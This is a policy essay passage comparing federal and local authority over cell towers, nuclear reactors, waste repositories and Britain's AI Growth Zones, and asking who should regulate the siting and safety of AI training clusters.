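Congress faced a similar conflict over mobile phone towers in the 1990s. Phone companies needed enough towers for continuous coverage, and many towns wanted none. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 preserved local authority over zoning but limited it, as the Second Circuit explained in *N.Y. SMSA Ltd. P'ship v. Town of Clarkstown* (2010).

Under the act, a town may not unreasonably favour one company over another that offers an equivalent service, and its rules may not have the effect of prohibiting service. The town must decide within a reasonable time, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set in 2009 at 90 days for equipment on an existing structure and 150 days for a new tower. If it refuses, it must do so in writing and support the decision with substantial evidence. If a tower's radio emissions meet federal limits, the town may not refuse it because of their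 environmental effects, which courts read as including health effects.

Clarkstown, New York, gave preference to certain less conspicuous antenna technologies. A court struck down the preference because only federal law governs the technical side of wireless service. So a town can decide where a tower goes but not how it works. A comparable law for AI would let a county set distances and noise limits but not choose the chips or the size of the training run.

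The system got towers built. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, counted about 30,000 cell sites at the end of 1996 and about 253,000 at the end of 2010. Demand for mobile phones would have produced many of them anyway, but local zoning didn't prevent a national network.

The rule about emissions has worked less well. Congress gave the FCC 180 days to finish its exposure limits, so a federal standard was in place soon after towns lost the power to set their own. But the FCC then left those limits largely unchanged. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the FCC had failed to explain why the limits still protected people from harms other than cancer, and ordered it to reconsider. For 25 years, towns that thought the limits were out of date could not use zoning to respond, and residents who feared radiation learned to object to the effect on the view instead.

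That arrangement would be much riskier for AI because training methods improve every year, while the physics of radio waves is the same as it was in 1996. A federal standard for training could be obsolete before courts resolved the first lawsuit over it.

### Reactors

Congress divided authority over nuclear power by subject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls radiological safety, including the distances its siting rules require. States decide whether they need a plant, what it may charge and how it fits their land use plans.

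States can block nuclear plants for economic reasons but not for radiation safety. In the early 1970s, the courts ruled that Minnesota couldn't set stricter limits on a reactor's radioactive releases than the federal ones. But in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that halted new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Court accepted that California was worried about cost, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, but it would have ruled against the state if the reason given had been safety.

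This division encourages officials to hide their reasons. Vermont's legislature passed laws that would have let it close the Vermont Yankee reactor, and a federal appeals court struck them down in 2013 after concluding from the legislative record that safety was the real motive. The owner closed the plant the following year anyway because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable.

Federal control over safety also didn't guarantee that a licensed plant would run. A utility spent about $6 billion building a reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island. In 1983, Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate the area and, with the state's support, refused to take part in emergency planning. The planning relied on county police and buses, which the federal government couldn't supply. The plant did some low-power testing but never operated commercially, and in 1989 the utility agreed to give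 it up.

A frontier training cluster depends less on local cooperation than a reactor does, but it still needs roads, water, fire protection and usually a grid connection. A county could delay each of these even after losing its zoning power.

### Waste sites

Hazardous waste plants, like AI training facilities, can serve a wide area while their neighbours bear most of the local burden. Massachusetts tried to solve this with a 1980 law that combined compensation with limited preemption. If a developer proposed a treatment plant on industrial land, the town could not use new zoning rules to keep it out. The developer and a local committee then negotiated safety measures and payments, and an arbitrator could settle the terms if they failed to agree.

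Economists admired the design, but it produced no plants. Developers made several proposals during the 1980s, and local opposition or state refusal ended them all. Residents had little reason to negotiate the terms of something they didn't want, especially when taking part might look like consent.

Compensation can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss district whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository, and 50.8 per cent said yes. When the offer included several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to 24.6 per cent. Some people apparently stopped seeing hosting as a civic duty once money was involved, and others may have taken the payment as a sign of danger. Offering money to a suspicious town could also reduce support for a data centre, although a data centre is a familiar commercial project and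 people already expect it to pay.

The federal government tried to force Nevada to accept the country's most radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain. In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only that site. Nevada formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection. The state kept fighting in court and refused the water permits the repository needed, and in 2010 the Obama administration abandoned the project. The site has never received any waste. Because the government failed to start collecting spent fuel in 1998 as it had promised, it has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages.

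Congress also tried to make the states deal with less dangerous radioactive waste. A 1985 law required any state that hadn't arranged for disposal by a deadline to take ownership of the waste produced there. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement because Congress had no authority to force a state to do this.

Consent-based siting starts by asking for willing hosts. Finland gave municipalities an absolute veto over a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept one. Eurajoki already had two reactors, so its residents knew the industry and relied on its taxes. The process was slow because the vote followed years of geological studies at several sites, but Eurajoki still wanted the project afterwards.

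Clusters should be easier to place by consent than nuclear waste, because they don't need a particular kind of rock and many counties want the revenue. The American record doesn't show that overriding local decisions would be quicker.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain combines local consent with strong central power. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, where it would help developers obtain planning permission and electricity. Local authorities and companies apply to host a zone, and each site is supposed to be able to reach at least 500 megawatts. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

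A council outside the zones can still refuse a data centre, but the minister responsible for planning can overturn the refusal on appeal. In May 2025 the minister approved a data centre on protected green belt land near Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire that the council had rejected. No American official has a comparable general power to grant planning permission for a private project.

### Who should decide about AI

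The need for expertise is a strong argument for national control of model safety. County planners can check a noise study or measure a setback, and state utility regulators understand the grid, but neither group can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. A national agency can hire people who can, and share classified warnings with them. Having 3,000 counties do the same would be wasteful and probably impossible.

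The reach of the harm is also a reason for federal control over dangerous models, but a less decisive one. Counties should handle noise, and states or regions should handle strain on the grid. For a dangerous model, Congress represents both the Americans who might suffer and those who might benefit, but not people abroad, who could suffer just as much. A national government may also focus more on a race with China than on accidents at home. West Virginia's legislators gave national security as a reason for removing local limits, and Congress could do the same. Moving a decision to a higher level of government therefore does not ensure a more cautious decision.

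Congress could set national minimum safety standards for frontier clusters and let states and counties add stricter rules. Federal air pollution law generally works this way for factories and power plants. Under the model used for nuclear reactors, however, states may not demand more safety than the federal regulator does.

A stricter local rule adds little protection against a harm that can move elsewhere, unless the company has a strong reason to stay. Suppose a national rule required every site that trains above 10²⁶ FLOP to protect its model weights to a certain standard. If one county demanded twice as many guards and the company built in another county that applied only the national rule, the public would get no more protection than the national rule provides.

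A minimum standard would therefore provide most of the safety benefit, and letting counties exceed it would reduce safety very little. It might harm developers more, since a county could call a ban a security standard. Congress could address that by allowing stricter local rules on noise, water, fire and distance but reserving model security and testing for a federal agency. This would repeat the division of authority over nuclear reactors, and would likewise tempt local governments to disguise their motives. It would also be hard to justify before the federal standards existed, because preemption would then remove local safeguards, however weak, without replacing them.

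A national safety agency might also want training clusters in a few guarded places. Insisting on one particular county would risk the kind of state opposition that helped stall the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository. If fifty counties were suitable, the agency could instead set the security requirements and ask which of them wanted a campus.
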